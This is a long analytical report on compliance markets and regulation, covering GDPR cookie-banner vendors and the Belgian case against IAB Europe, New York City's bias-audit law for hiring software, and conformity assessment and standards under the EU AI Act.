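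The researchers then tested whether banner design changes people's answers by giving 40 people in the United States a browser extension that showed different banners as they browsed. Removing "reject all" from the first page raised the rate of consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. The sample was small, young and mostly university-educated, so the exact figure may not hold elsewhere. The direction of the effect is more certain, because 93% of interactions never went past the first page. Only 17 of 1,280 answers consented to a particular selection of purposes or companies, which is the kind of fine distinction the law is meant to let people make.

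Matte and colleagues studied 1,426 European websites that used the TCF, comparing what each consent string recorded with what the visitor had done. On 141 of these sites, the string recorded consent before the visitor had chosen anything. They then examined 560 sites by hand and found at least one suspected violation on 54% of them. Visitors could refuse on 508 of the 560 sites, but 27 of those recorded consent even after a refusal. Pages sent an average of 23 tracking requests before any choice, 29 after a refusal and 40 after an acceptance, so refusing led to less tracking than accepting but did not come close to stopping it.

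Researchers who examined sites by hand found that OneTrust's banners recorded consent too early on 37 of 50 sites. Banners from Quantcast, an advertising company that also supplied them, did so on 6 of 174. Neither study shows that a vendor intended this, but visitors cannot see the consent string, and a website owner who trusts the software is unlikely to check it.

### Vendors or regulators: what improved the banners

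The 2025 survey used a similar minimum standard and took account of how visible the buttons were. By that measure 15% of banners complied. Because the criteria and the sample differ, this does not show that banners had barely improved since 2020. Fewer than half of the banners offered a way to refuse on the first page, but most studies from around 2020 had found that on less than 10%. The differences between vendors were large:

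| Supplier | Share of supplied banners | Minimally compliant |
|---|---|---|
| Usercentrics | 17% | 17% |
| CookieYes | 12% | 8% |
| OneTrust | 8% | 41% |
| Osano | 7% | 4% |
| Complianz | 6% | 9% |
| Shopify | 1% | 65% |

The choice of vendor accounted for 17.8% of the variation in compliance. Official guidance accounted for 0.8%, and fines had no detectable effect. Nouwens and colleagues warn against concluding that fines don't work, since no complete record of them exists. The 17.8% may also overstate vendors' influence, because a cautious company may both choose a stricter vendor and set up its banner properly.

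*A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance* (Dimova, Toubiana and colleagues, 2026) reaches a different conclusion about regulators. The researchers replayed archived copies of 11,364 European websites from 2018 to 2024. Among the 2,479 that had a banner throughout, the share offering both "accept" and "reject" rose from 2.9% to 30.7%. This share was clearly higher in countries whose regulators published guidance, and somewhat higher in countries with more enforcement cases. Home-made banners improved at about the same pace as vendors' banners, and vendors' new customers did not get noticeably better banners than their earlier customers. The researchers conclude that website owners made the changes and that vendors responded little to regulators.

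The trend is too large to dismiss, even though archived pages miss about half of all banners and one of the five researchers works for the CNIL, whose fines the study treats as a turning point. In December 2021 the CNIL fined Google and Meta for making it harder to refuse cookies than to accept them, and Google then changed its banner across the EU. This may also explain why the two studies disagree, because if a fine in France changes banners in Poland, comparing countries with and without fines will show little difference.

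The CNIL has since issued more large fines, two of them above €100 million, and the Dutch regulator has sent over 200 warnings since April 2025, according to Hogan Lovells' *Beyond the banner*. Private complaints have worked too. In 2021 the privacy group noyb challenged about 500 websites that used OneTrust's banners, and within months 42% of them had fixed the problems.

The vendors have a reasonable defence. Without them, a small site would have had to interpret the law itself, record each visitor's choice and pass it to every advertiser on the page. CookieYes offers a free version of its software, and Usercentrics' cheapest plan costs €50 a month. In the 2025 survey's statistical model, most large vendors did better than home-made banners, though the gain ranged from 37 percentage points for OneTrust to about one for Osano. IAB Europe's published documentation of the TCF format also let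 outsiders check what banners recorded, and Matte and colleagues could not have detected false signals without it.

In *Ban Cookie Banners*, the law professor Klonick (2025) rejects consent banners altogether, arguing that they make surveillance seem normal without preventing it. The evidence supports much of her criticism, since few people make detailed choices and tracking continued after refusals. But many people refuse when they can do so on the first page, so the design rules that regulators enforced had some value for visitors.

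### The Belgian case against IAB Europe

Regulators have mostly pursued website owners and large platforms. The Belgian Data Protection Authority instead pursued IAB Europe, the Brussels-based organisation behind the format. In February 2022 the authority ruled that the TCF broke the GDPR, fined IAB Europe €250,000 and gave it two months to submit a compliance plan. The other EU regulators concerned endorsed the decision. IAB Europe appealed to the Market Court, part of the Brussels Court of Appeal, which referred two questions to the EU's Court of Justice.

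The first question was whether the consent string is personal data. The string contains only a person's preferences, but the system also places a cookie on the device, and together the two can be linked to the user's IP address, as SCL's *Belgian Market Court confirms limited role of IAB Europe in the TCF* (2025) explains. The second question was whether IAB Europe is a "joint controller", meaning that it shares legal responsibility for deciding why and how others use the data. IAB Europe argued that it only set a standard. In March 2024 the Court of Justice held that such a string can be personal data and that a trade body such as IAB Europe can be a joint controller.

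In its final ruling on 14 May 2025, the Market Court annulled the 2022 decision on procedural grounds, but it then decided the case itself and confirmed the violations and the fine. It held that IAB Europe is a joint controller for the recording of users' preferences within the TCF, but not for what happens entirely within OpenRTB, the separate protocol for advertising auctions, according to the Belgian DPA's *The Market Court rules in the IAB Europe case* (2025).

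IAB Europe and Amnesty International both welcomed the ruling. IAB Europe (2025) stressed the annulment and the limits the court placed on IAB Europe's role, while Amnesty's *Brussels court ruling on tracking-based ads a major win* (2025) treated the ruling as a judgment against the consent model behind tracking-based advertising. Thomas Adhumeau, writing for the consent vendor Didomi, complained that the court "annuls, but not entirely". IAB Europe lost on the point most important to other standard-setters, because it now shares liability for its own format. Amnesty's reading goes further than the court did, because the ruling left the auctions outside IAB Europe's responsibility and concerned version 2.0 of its consent framework, which IAB Europe had already replaced.

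Regulatory pressure changed the format. Researchers had found that on over 70% of the sites they sampled, advertisers got around refusals by using "legitimate interest", a separate legal ground that requires no consent. *One String to Rule Them All* (Aziz and Wilson, 2026) reports that IAB Europe closed that route in version 2.2.

The case also complicates Edelman's theory that judges come to accept the visible signs of compliance as compliance, because here the judges examined the industry's format and held its author partly responsible for it. But the final ruling came seven years after the format's launch, and the fine was small for an association that represents an entire industry. The judgment did not settle whether the companies that sell banners are controllers too. Dimova and colleagues want regulators to reconsider that question, because vendors currently risk little when a customer's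 banner breaks the law.

### The certification scheme that few companies use

Article 42 of the GDPR encourages voluntary certificates, seals and marks as an official way to show compliance. Under Article 43, they can be issued by a data-protection regulator or by a private body that a regulator or national accreditation body has approved. A certificate lasts up to three years. It covers particular uses of data, so a banner company can't buy one certificate that makes all its customers compliant.

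The first schemes took four years to appear. Luxembourg's regulator adopted a national scheme in May 2022, and that October the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, approved Europrivacy as the first EU-wide seal. Few companies have obtained certificates under either, and most still rely on ordinary contracts, commercial security audits and their own documents.

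Most of the compliance market grew up outside official GDPR certification, largely because certification demanded more of companies than vendors' marketing did and offered them little more in return. Certified companies remain fully liable for breaches. Regulators must take a certificate into account when they set a fine, but it creates no presumption of compliance, unlike a harmonised standard under the AI Act. Applicants must also pay for an outside examination against criteria that a regulator has approved. Vendors could advertise compliance without any certificate, and Waldman found that most privacy-technology firms did so.

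### The proposal to replace banners

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that would amend the GDPR, the cookie rules and other digital laws. Rijo (2026) reports in *Explaining Digital Omnibus* that supporters expected it to save €5 billion by 2029. The package would let visitors refuse cookies with one click, make sites wait six months before asking again, and add exemptions from consent. Article 88b would also let visitors set a preference once, in their browser or a similar tool, and require websites to respect it. Media companies, which rely heavily on advertising, would be exempt.

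A binding browser signal would threaten the vendors' core product, since a site that receives a visitor's choice automatically has less need to ask for it. Wider exemptions would also free some small sites from banners. Vendors would still have work storing refusals, reading signals and serving media companies exempt from the signal rule, but sites would have less reason to pay for banner design.

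EU member states removed Article 88b from the Council's draft on 18 June 2026, according to *19 groups ask EU to re-insert the cookie banner fix* (Rijo, 2026). *Deutschland und Google wollen Cookie-Banner retten* (Dachwitz, 2026) reports that the removal followed intensive lobbying and names Google and the German government as defenders of the existing banners. Google has several interests here, since it makes the most widely used browser, sells advertising and supplies its own consent tool. In the study by Dimova and colleagues, Google's consent and anti-ad-blocking service appeared on up to 16% of the sites with a vendor's banner.

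The deletion is consistent with successful lobbying, but the evidence does not show which of Google's interests motivated the lobbying or whether governments would have dropped the article anyway. The specialist banner companies had the most to lose and the clearest motive to oppose the article, but both reports name Google in the headline, and the evidence does not show that the banner companies changed the text.

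Nineteen digital-rights groups asked the EU institutions in September to restore the measure, under the slogan "Kill the cookie banner". They call it the only real simplification in the package, according to Euractiv's *Simplification des bannières de cookies*. Experience in California suggests that a signal alone would not be enough. Companies covered by the state's privacy law must honour Global Privacy Control, a browser setting that tells sites not to sell or share a visitor's data. Aziz and Wilson tested this setting, vendors' banners and the advertising industry's consent strings on 7,896 websites in 2025. Opting out by any method only slightly reduced how much advertising content loaded, and 82.7% of the advertisers never received a consent string. California's law works by opt-out, while EU law requires opt-in, so the result does not transfer exactly. But in both systems, the visitor's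 choice has to reach hundreds of companies the visitor cannot see, and someone has to check that it did.

The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. The text shortens the time a site must wait before asking again after a refusal to four months, and exempts two advertising uses from consent: measuring contextual adverts and limiting how often a person sees the same advert, according to Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*. It places no duty on browsers. This version is better for vendors than the Commission's, because a site would still need software to ask for consent, store the refusal and track when it may ask again.

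The data and cookie rules are not yet law because they still need the European Parliament's agreement, although the part of the package that delays duties under the AI Act has been in force since July. The Parliament's political groups were far apart in early October, according to *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026). The Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, according to *Daten-Omnibus* (KIberblick, 2026). It can negotiate with the Council and the Commission only after that, so Article 88b could still return.

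## New York City's hiring-algorithm law: how the bias audit was defined

Local Law 144 made New York City the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. The city council passed it in November 2021, and it became law without the mayor's signature. How much work it would create for auditors depended on who counted as an independent auditor and how far an employer had to rely on a tool before the law applied. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) settled both questions in a rule published in three versions between September 2022 and April 2023. Companies that sell audits and companies that sell hiring tools both commented on the drafts, and mostly wanted different things.

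### What the law requires

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) applies to employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen candidates for jobs or promotion in the city. It defines such a tool as a computational process, based on machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI, that produces a simple output, such as a score or recommendation, which is used "to substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". A program that ranks résumés is a typical example. The law excludes spreadsheets, calculators and junk-mail filters.

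An employer may use a covered tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has posted a summary of the results on its website. The employer must also give candidates who live in the city at least ten business days' notice that it will use the tool, and tell them which qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess. Candidates may ask for a different selection process, but the employer does not have to provide one.

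The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one. Each day of use without a valid audit is a separate violation, as is each missing notice. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) puts the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year, but notes that the law does not specify whether to count violations by tool, applicant or job posting. The law places all these duties on the employer and none on the company that built the tool, partly because a city has little power over developers based elsewhere.

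### How auditors calculate bias

The audit centres on a figure called the impact ratio. The auditor first works out each group's selection rate, which is the share of its applicants whom the tool selects, and then divides it by the rate of the group with the highest one. Suppose 400 men and 400 women apply for a job, and the tool selects 200 of the men and 120 of the women:

- Men's selection rate: 200 / 400 = 0.50
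- Women's selection rate: 120 / 400 = 0.30
- Women's impact ratio: 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.60

The auditor repeats the calculation for each race and ethnicity category, and for each combination of sex with race or ethnicity. The audit does not cover age or disability.

Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in federal employment law, a ratio below 0.80 suggests possible discrimination and invites further investigation. The tool in the example would have had to select 160 women to reach 0.80. New York's department took its formula from the federal guidelines that contain the rule but did not adopt the threshold. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.60 has therefore complied with Local Law 144 and may keep using the tool. A rejected applicant could still cite the figure in a lawsuit under other discrimination laws, which gives employers a reason not to publish it.

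DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) includes example audits as guidance. In one, a tool scores applicants for "culture fit", and the impact ratio is 0.33 for Asian women and 0.47 for white men. The rule attaches no consequence to either result.

That example also shows a weakness in the method, which is that one applicant's score can change nearly every group's result. When a tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median of all applicants, and compares each share with the highest one. The example has 168 applicants, of whom four are Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men. Three of the four score above the median, a rate of 75%, which ties with Hispanic men for the highest. If the fourth had too, the rate would have been 100%, and nearly every other group's ratio would have fallen by about a quarter.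 Auditors may leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data, but these four men make up 2.4%.

The September 2022 draft compared groups' average scores, but the department switched to the median in December and kept it in the final rule. Holistic AI, which sells AI audits and governance software, had warned in a comment listed on DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* (2023) that the median test can miss disparities when scores fall into two clusters. Suppose half the men score 95 and the other half 45, while half the women score 55 and the other half 5. The overall median is 50, half of each group scores above it, and the impact ratio is a perfect 1.00. Yet an employer that interviews only applicants who score above 80 would interview no women.

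### Who counts as an independent auditor

The statute requires "an impartial evaluation by an independent auditor" but does not define "independent". The first draft of the rules, in DCWP's *Notice of Public Hearing and Opportunity to Comment on Proposed Rules* (2022), accepted any person or group not involved in using or developing the tool, which would have let an employer use its own staff from another department. The draft's example was even looser, with the company that sold the tool auditing it at the employer's request.

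The December draft, published in a second *Notice of Public Hearing and Opportunity to Comment on Proposed Rules* (2022), closed both gaps. It barred anyone who had been involved in using, developing or distributing the tool from auditing it. It also barred auditors who, during the audit, had an employment relationship with the employer or the tool's seller, or a direct or material indirect financial interest in either. In the revised example, the seller gives its data to an independent auditor. The final rule kept this definition unchanged.

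Ten people spoke about the December draft at an online hearing on January 23, 2023 (transcript in DCWP 2023). Jason Albert spoke for ADP, which provides payroll and personnel services to more than a million employers. He asked the department to restore the September definition, arguing that a company's own experts often know its systems best and that the outside audit industry was "still nascent".

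Ryan Carrier runs ForHumanity, a non-profit that writes criteria for AI audits. He asked the city to adopt the Sarbanes-Oxley definition of auditor independence, which limits the consulting that auditors can do for the companies they audit.

The department agreed to neither request. In-house audits stayed banned, but the rule doesn't list forbidden services, so an auditor can apparently also advise the employer it audits. That gap matters because some auditors in *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) described wider consulting on responsible AI as more lucrative than a yearly or one-off audit. Some saw no conflict in doing both. Others thought that an auditor who gives advice is no longer independent, and two participants rejected the word "auditor" for their own services. The paper also reports that some employers had audited their tools in-house, reasoning that another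 department was independent enough.

The December change benefited audit firms, since every employer with a covered tool now had to hire an outside auditor. It is less clear whether those firms brought the change about. The department attributed it to comments on its first draft, but the commenters it listed were employers, employment agencies, law firms, tool developers and advocacy organisations, with no mention of auditors. At the January hearing, advocates who did not sell audits also welcomed the stricter definition.

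Audit firms also lost potential business when the department let employers that use the same tool rely on a single shared audit, as long as each employer contributes any data of its own. According to Albert, several commenters had wanted every employer to commission its own audit, even of a shared tool. ADP, whose tools serve many employers, praised the department's decision.

A commenter identified only as Chris wrote on the department's website that auditing was becoming an industry with "economic interests" of its own and that its auditors should have to follow rules, as financial auditors do. The city's rule limits an auditor's ties to the companies involved, but it sets no qualifications for auditors and does not provide for inspections like those US accounting firms face.

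### When a tool "substantially assists" a decision

In September, the department proposed that a tool "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement in any of three situations:

- The employer relies on the tool's output alone.
- The employer gives the output more weight than any other criterion.
- The employer uses the output to "overrule or modify" conclusions reached in other ways, including by people.

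In December the department deleted the words "or modify", and the final rule kept the shorter version.

The test depends on how an employer uses a tool, so the same software can be covered at one company and exempt at another. If an employer bases 40% of its decision on the tool's score, 30% on an interview and 30% on work experience, the score has the most weight and the employer needs an audit. If all three count equally, it doesn't need one, although the score may still decide who gets the job. The deleted words could have covered some of these cases. For example, a recruiter who moves a candidate from fifth place to third after seeing a score has arguably modified a conclusion without overruling it.

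Seven of the ten witnesses at the January hearing argued that the department had defined the tools too narrowly. One of them, Shea Brown of the audit firm BABL AI, called the bar "excessively high". He said that, in his company's experience, employers very rarely rely on a tool's output alone or let it overrule people. Most tools assist human decisions, so employers and sellers could claim an exemption by describing the score as one factor among many. Brown asked the department to delete its definition and keep only the council's wording. BABL AI would have gained customers from that change, but witnesses who did not sell audits gave the department similar accounts of how employers use the tools.

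Pymetrics, which sells hiring assessments and would itself have needed audits, raised one of the sharpest objections. In a statement read out by a colleague, its founder, Frida Polli, warned that the draft would exempt many, if not most, hiring technologies. Polli had supported the bill since 2020, when she told the council that employers had too little public information to tell fair tools from unfair ones. Pymetrics also had a commercial reason to want a broad law, since a company that trusts its own results gains when older rivals have to publish theirs.

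Selvena Brooks-Powers, a council member who had voted for the law, told the department that people always play some part in hiring and that its draft wording could give employers a loophole. She and some other witnesses described the draft as covering only tools that replace or overrule people, but it also covered tools given more weight than any other factor. The criticism still has force because only the employer knows how much weight it gives a score.

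The department also had to define machine learning and the related techniques. Both drafts required, among other things, that the developer had refined the model "through cross-validation or by using training and testing data". Cross-validation means repeatedly fitting a model to one part of the data and checking it on the rest. Nathan Mondragon of HireVue, which sells video interviews and assessments, objected that this step is optional, so a seller could skip it and escape the law. He did not mention that using training and testing data would also satisfy the requirement, a condition most developers would meet. Brown wanted the whole definition removed, because simple algorithms can discriminate too.

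The final rule dropped the cross-validation condition. The law firm Proskauer noted that this widened the definition of machine learning, while the narrow meaning of "substantially assist" remained.

| Witness | What it sells or does | Main requests | Final rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADP | Personnel services and hiring tools | In-house auditors; later enforcement; shared audits | Refused the first, granted the other two |
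| ForHumanity | Criteria for AI audits | Sarbanes-Oxley independence; broader definitions | Kept the stricter December wording; dropped the cross-validation condition |
| BABL AI | Audits | Remove the definitions of "substantially assist" and machine learning | Dropped only the cross-validation condition |
| Pymetrics | Hiring assessments | Cover all automated hiring tools | Refused |
| HireVue | Video interviews and assessments | Fix the cross-validation condition; relief from the ten-day notice | Granted the first, refused the second |

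The later enforcement date was one of ADP's two gains. The department had already postponed enforcement from January to April 2023, and enforcement began on July 5, according to a DCWP guide (2023).

### Whether lobbying narrowed the law

Groves and colleagues sorted 46 written comments on the December draft by type of author. They counted 13 civil society organisations, seven developers of hiring systems, six employment law firms, four audit firms and three employment platforms. Labour groups were poorly represented. Developers and platforms generally found the law too broad and burdensome, while civil society groups feared that companies would evade it. Industry commenters wanted to keep the "substantially assist" criterion, but civil society groups often wanted it removed. The audit firms supported independent audits, partly because of market incentives.

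The researchers also interviewed 17 experts and practitioners (the preprint of *Auditing Work* gives 16). Participants who knew how the law was drafted said AI vendors and large employers had tried to water down the definition. The researchers conclude that industry lobbying narrowed the definition until most companies considered their tools exempt.

The record supports only part of that conclusion. The three-part test was already in the September draft, before the department had published anything for companies to comment on. The only later cut removed "or modify". The department listed its change to the definition among those that resulted from comments, and said it wanted the definition to be "focused". By the time the 46 comments arrived, industry only needed the department to keep the existing wording.

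The timing of the deletion of "or modify" is consistent with influence, and the department credits comments for the change but does not say whose. The evidence of influence on the test as a whole is what interviewees recalled, and many of them sold services that a narrow law made less necessary. Some of the researchers had also taken a side. Two of the five work at Data & Society, a research institute whose *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* had argued that a draft defined the tools too narrowly.

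The claim that "vendors weakened the law" also conflates the hiring-tool industry with the audit industry. Sellers and users of hiring tools benefited from the narrow definition, and many of them asked for it, though Pymetrics did not. At least one prominent audit seller asked for a broader one and did not get it. The department held a session for the audit industry in May 2023, but it had already adopted the rule by then. The slides from that session, DCWP's *Roundtable with Audit Industry Stakeholders* (2023), describe the tools the law covers.

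BABL AI's preferred wording would have covered more tools but might not have been easier to enforce. Without a definition of "substantially", employers could still have argued over its meaning until the department or a court settled it. Polli read the council's text as covering any automated system that collects data from applicants, analyses it by computation and gives the employer an interpretation. An inspector could check whether a tool fits that reading by examining the product, without knowing how a recruiter uses it.

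None of the ten witnesses asked for a failing score. The omission began with the council's law, which requires only a test and a published summary. Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist at New York University, came closest to asking for a harder audit. She wanted auditors to check whether the tools work, and described a personality test that often gave different profiles for the same résumé depending on whether it was a PDF or plain text. The department did not add such a check. The audit sellers at the hearing focused on how many tools would need an audit, which affects their income more directly than how hard the audit is to pass.

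### How many employers posted an audit

About five months after enforcement began, Wright and colleagues had 155 students act as job seekers and check 391 employers for the documents that the law requires. Only 18 employers (roughly 5%) had posted an audit report, and 13 (roughly 3%) had posted a notice to candidates.

These figures do not show that the other employers broke the law. An employer may have no such tool, or may have decided that its tool falls outside the definition. It may still be looking for an auditor, or may have sent its notices by email. It may also have commissioned an audit, disliked the result and kept it private, which would be a violation if it kept using the tool. In each case, an outsider finds nothing posted on the employer's website. The researchers call this "null compliance", meaning that the public can count employers that comply but not those that fail to.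 The city keeps no central register of audits.

Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.80. The tools may well be fair, but the same pattern could appear if employers with poor results didn't publish them. The fine for not publishing is small compared with the possible cost of a discrimination lawsuit, so those employers have a strong reason to withhold their results.

Groves and colleagues found 19 audits in a looser search, five of them from companies that sell hiring tools and had no duty to commission an audit. That is a small market for a service the law was supposed to make compulsory in a city with many thousands of employers. One participant said clients' first question was often whether an audit was a good use of resources.

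Auditors also had trouble doing the work properly. The tool's seller often holds the data, and the law does not require it to cooperate. One auditor said it would be easy to pick rows of data "that would give stellar results", though the auditor said they would not do so. Some audits guessed applicants' race or sex from their names, which the rules forbid. One client had no data on sex and assumed an even split between men and women. Such an audit meets the posting requirement unless someone examines it.

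### The Comptroller's audit and what has changed since

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits state and local agencies, published a review of the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller judged the system "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies.

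That gap is more striking because all 32 companies had at least tried to comply. They came from lists of employers with published audits that researchers at Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The comparison therefore leaves out every employer that posted nothing. The potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the data and methods behind them, the auditors' independence and the public posting. The Comptroller called them potential because nobody had fully investigated them, so the true number could be lower than 17.

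The independence rule is among the clearer parts of the law, yet officials missed possible breaches of it in documents they had. The department's reviewers had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

The department relied mainly on complaints to find violations, but when auditors placed test calls to 311, the city's information line, 75% never reached the department. One operator told the caller to complain to the employer. Applicants also may not know that a tool scored them, so the small number of complaints is poor evidence that employers comply.

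The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources kept it dependent on complaints. It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, train its staff, consult the technology office and monitor whether employers renew their audits each year. But it declined to study why it receives so few complaints or to set up a process for finding unreported violations. It also declined to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had found, though it might review some.

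Wright and colleagues read the law as giving the department no power to look for violations on its own initiative. The Comptroller thought that the law allows proactive enforcement but that the department rarely tries it.

Timko and Schmidt of DCI and the law firm DLA Piper both told employers to expect stricter enforcement, and both firms sell help with it. DLA Piper suggests that employers have outside counsel review their existing audits, and DCI offers audits under this law. Compliance firms therefore have a reason to emphasize the risk of a fine, even when the regulator has declined to look for violators.

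The department has since become more active overall. Sam Levine, who came from the Federal Trade Commission, took charge in early 2026, and WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department now has more money and staff and enforces the law more aggressively. Its latest AI proposal, from October, would require companies to disclose that they use customer-service chatbots and to let customers speak to a person, according to Sundaram's *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots* (2026). The city is also working on a broader strategy for AI's effects on workers and consumers, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026).

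The hiring rule appears not to have changed since 2023. More staff could help the department catch faulty audits at employers that admit to using a covered tool. At employers that don't admit it, an investigator would have to establish how much weight recruiters give to a score. The department has said it will conduct interviews and ask for demonstrations of the tools "where appropriate".

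## The EU AI Act: certifiers, consultants and technical standards

New York City requires employers to hire an outside auditor before they use a scoring tool. The EU's AI Act requires far more of the company that makes such a tool, but it usually lets that company assess its own compliance. Certifiers wanted independent assessment to be the default and mostly failed to get it. Certifiers, consultancies and technology companies all have seats on the committee that writes the Act's technical standards. That committee has run late, and in July 2026 the EU postponed the Act's main duties, largely because the standards were not ready.

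The postponed duties apply to "high-risk" systems. These make up an estimated 10% to 15% of all AI, according to *Bias baked in* (2025), a report by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying. The provider, the Act's term for the company that puts a system on the market, must manage the system's risks, control the quality of its training data, document the system, provide for human oversight and reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy. It must also complete a conformity assessment before selling the system.

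### Which systems need an outside assessor

The European Commission's *Article 43*, an online copy of the provision as adopted in 2024, sorts high-risk systems into three groups:

- **Biometric systems**, such as face recognition. A provider that has fully applied harmonised standards may choose between checking the system itself and paying a notified body. If the standards don't exist, or the provider has applied only part of them, it must use a notified body.
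- **Other stand-alone systems**, used in areas such as education, hiring, credit, policing and border control. The provider checks the system itself.
- **AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover**, such as medical devices, lifts and toys. The provider follows the procedure in the product's own law, which may or may not involve a notified body.

Most stand-alone systems fall in the second group because only one of the eight areas on the Act's list, biometrics, allows for a notified body. Even in biometrics, a public supervisor rather than a private certifier acts as the notified body when a system is meant for police, immigration or asylum authorities.

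Certifiers have mixed interests in the standards. A finished standard gives them something to test against, and they can sell voluntary certificates based on it. But it also lets makers of face-recognition systems do without the notified body they would otherwise have to pay.

The Commission can extend outside assessment to the other seven areas without a new law, but it must consider how well self-assessment is working and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. The capacity condition is awkward for certifiers, who have little reason to prepare for assessments that nobody yet has to buy.

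### A hiring tool and a medical device

Suppose a company sells software that ranks résumés.

1. The company establishes that the tool is high-risk, since hiring is on the Act's list. The Act exempts listed systems that do only a narrow, low-risk task, but never those that profile people, so a ranking tool can't use the exemption.
2. It sets up a quality management system, meaning written procedures for design, testing, data handling and complaints, and compiles the technical documentation.
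3. Its own staff confirm that the procedures meet the Act's requirements, that the documentation shows a compliant system, and that the company really designed the tool as the documentation describes.
4. It signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark that EU law requires on many products, and registers the tool in an EU database.
5. It repeats the assessment if it later changes the tool substantially.

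Nobody outside the company has to read the documentation before the tool starts scoring applicants. A national authority can demand it afterwards, and fines for breaches can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. New York's bias audit examines much less, but an independent auditor has to do it and the employer has to publish the result.

EU medical-device law generally requires a notified body to approve software that marks possible tumours on scans, and that requirement makes the software high-risk under the AI Act.

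1. The company picks a notified body. In the AI Act's own procedure it must declare that it has not lodged the same application with another one, according to the text of Annex VII on artificialintelligenceact.eu, which makes it harder to shop around for a lenient assessor.
2. The notified body examines the device under medical-device law and checks the AI Act's requirements as part of the same assessment.
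3. It may have access to the data used to train and test the software. If the company's tests don't satisfy it, it can ask for more or run its own. As a last resort it can examine the trained model itself.
4. If the training data fall short, the company must retrain the software before it applies again.
5. Once the device passes, the company adds the CE mark, and the notified body returns for periodic audits.

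The last step comes partly from the Digital Omnibus on AI, the July 2026 law that amended the Act. In the version published on EUR-Lex, the provision on products also requires notified bodies to assess the manufacturer's quality management system and applies the AI Act's rules on follow-up audits. The law's preamble describes this as a technical correction. The change gives certifiers more work, but there is no sign that they wrote it, and under the same law, adding AI to a product does not by itself oblige a manufacturer to use a notified body.

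### What the certifiers asked for

TIC Council represents testing, inspection and certification companies worldwide, and TÜV-Verband represents the German TÜV inspection companies. Both trade associations responded to the Commission's 2021 proposal by asking for independent assessment of high-risk systems as a general rule, which their members would have been paid to carry out. They argued mainly that a company should not assess its own product when the product can harm people.

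The texts changed little on this point between the proposal and the final Act:

| | Commission proposal, 2021 | Parliament's position, 2023 | Final Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biometric systems covered | Remote identification | Identification, and systems that infer personal characteristics | Remote identification, categorisation and emotion recognition |
| When they need a notified body | When the maker has not fully applied standards or the Commission's own specifications | The same, and also when the maker thinks the system needs outside verification | As in the proposal |
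| Other stand-alone systems | Maker checks | Maker checks | Maker checks |
| Can the Commission extend outside assessment? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The certifiers gained two more kinds of biometric system to assess, but not the general rule they wanted. The Parliament also added a passage to the preamble on the need to develop outside assessment, and a version of it survived, though it is not binding. The Commission's reason for limiting outside assessment, "at least in an initial phase", was that professional certifiers' experience was in product safety, while stand-alone AI carries different kinds of risk.

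Corporate Europe Observatory counts self-assessment as a win for industry lobbying. If so, industry had won by the time the Commission proposed the Act in 2021. A 2020 Commission white paper had suggested that notified bodies could carry out the assessments, but the proposal left most assessments to the makers of the AI systems. Lobbying in the 14 months between the two documents could explain the change, and so could the Commission's worry about capacity. Either way, the change benefited AI developers and hurt the vendors who would have sold the assessments.

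BEUC, the European consumer organisation, had nothing to sell but, like the certifiers, wanted outside assessment of high-risk systems. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) note in *Can AI be Auditable?* that outsiders don't regard internal audits as credible or independent, partly because companies rarely share the results. Even specialists can overestimate how much outside checking the Act requires. The same chapter lists hiring and grading software among the systems that notified bodies must evaluate, but Article 43 doesn't require this.

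### How "appropriate" accuracy gets a meaning

The Act requires a résumé-ranking tool to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy and makes the provider state that level in the instructions. It doesn't say what level is appropriate or what accuracy means for such a tool, which could be agreeing with experienced recruiters or predicting who will do the job well. Other duties are just as open. The risks that remain after a provider has taken precautions must be "acceptable", and the provider's data must be "sufficiently representative".

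The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two private bodies that bring together Europe's national standards organisations, to make these words usable. They had set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. The Commission made its formal request in May 2023 and amended it in 2025. Groups within the committee write a draft, and the national organisations open it to public comment and then normally vote on it. The Commission then decides whether to cite the standard in the EU's Official Journal. Companies that follow a cited standard are presumed to comply, so most will use the committee's reading of "appropriate".

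A single standard has to cover both exam-grading programs and tools for power stations, so it can hardly set one accuracy score for all of them. It can set out how a provider should choose a measure, justify a threshold, test against it and record the result. Two hiring tools of very different quality could both meet such a standard if their makers followed the steps. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired JTC 21, told Corporate Europe Observatory that standards bodies tend to focus on process, which makes it harder to enforce an outcome. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a long-time participant in the work, gave the example of a company that completes every step a standard lists for finding and correcting bias in data and still sells a system that does harm.

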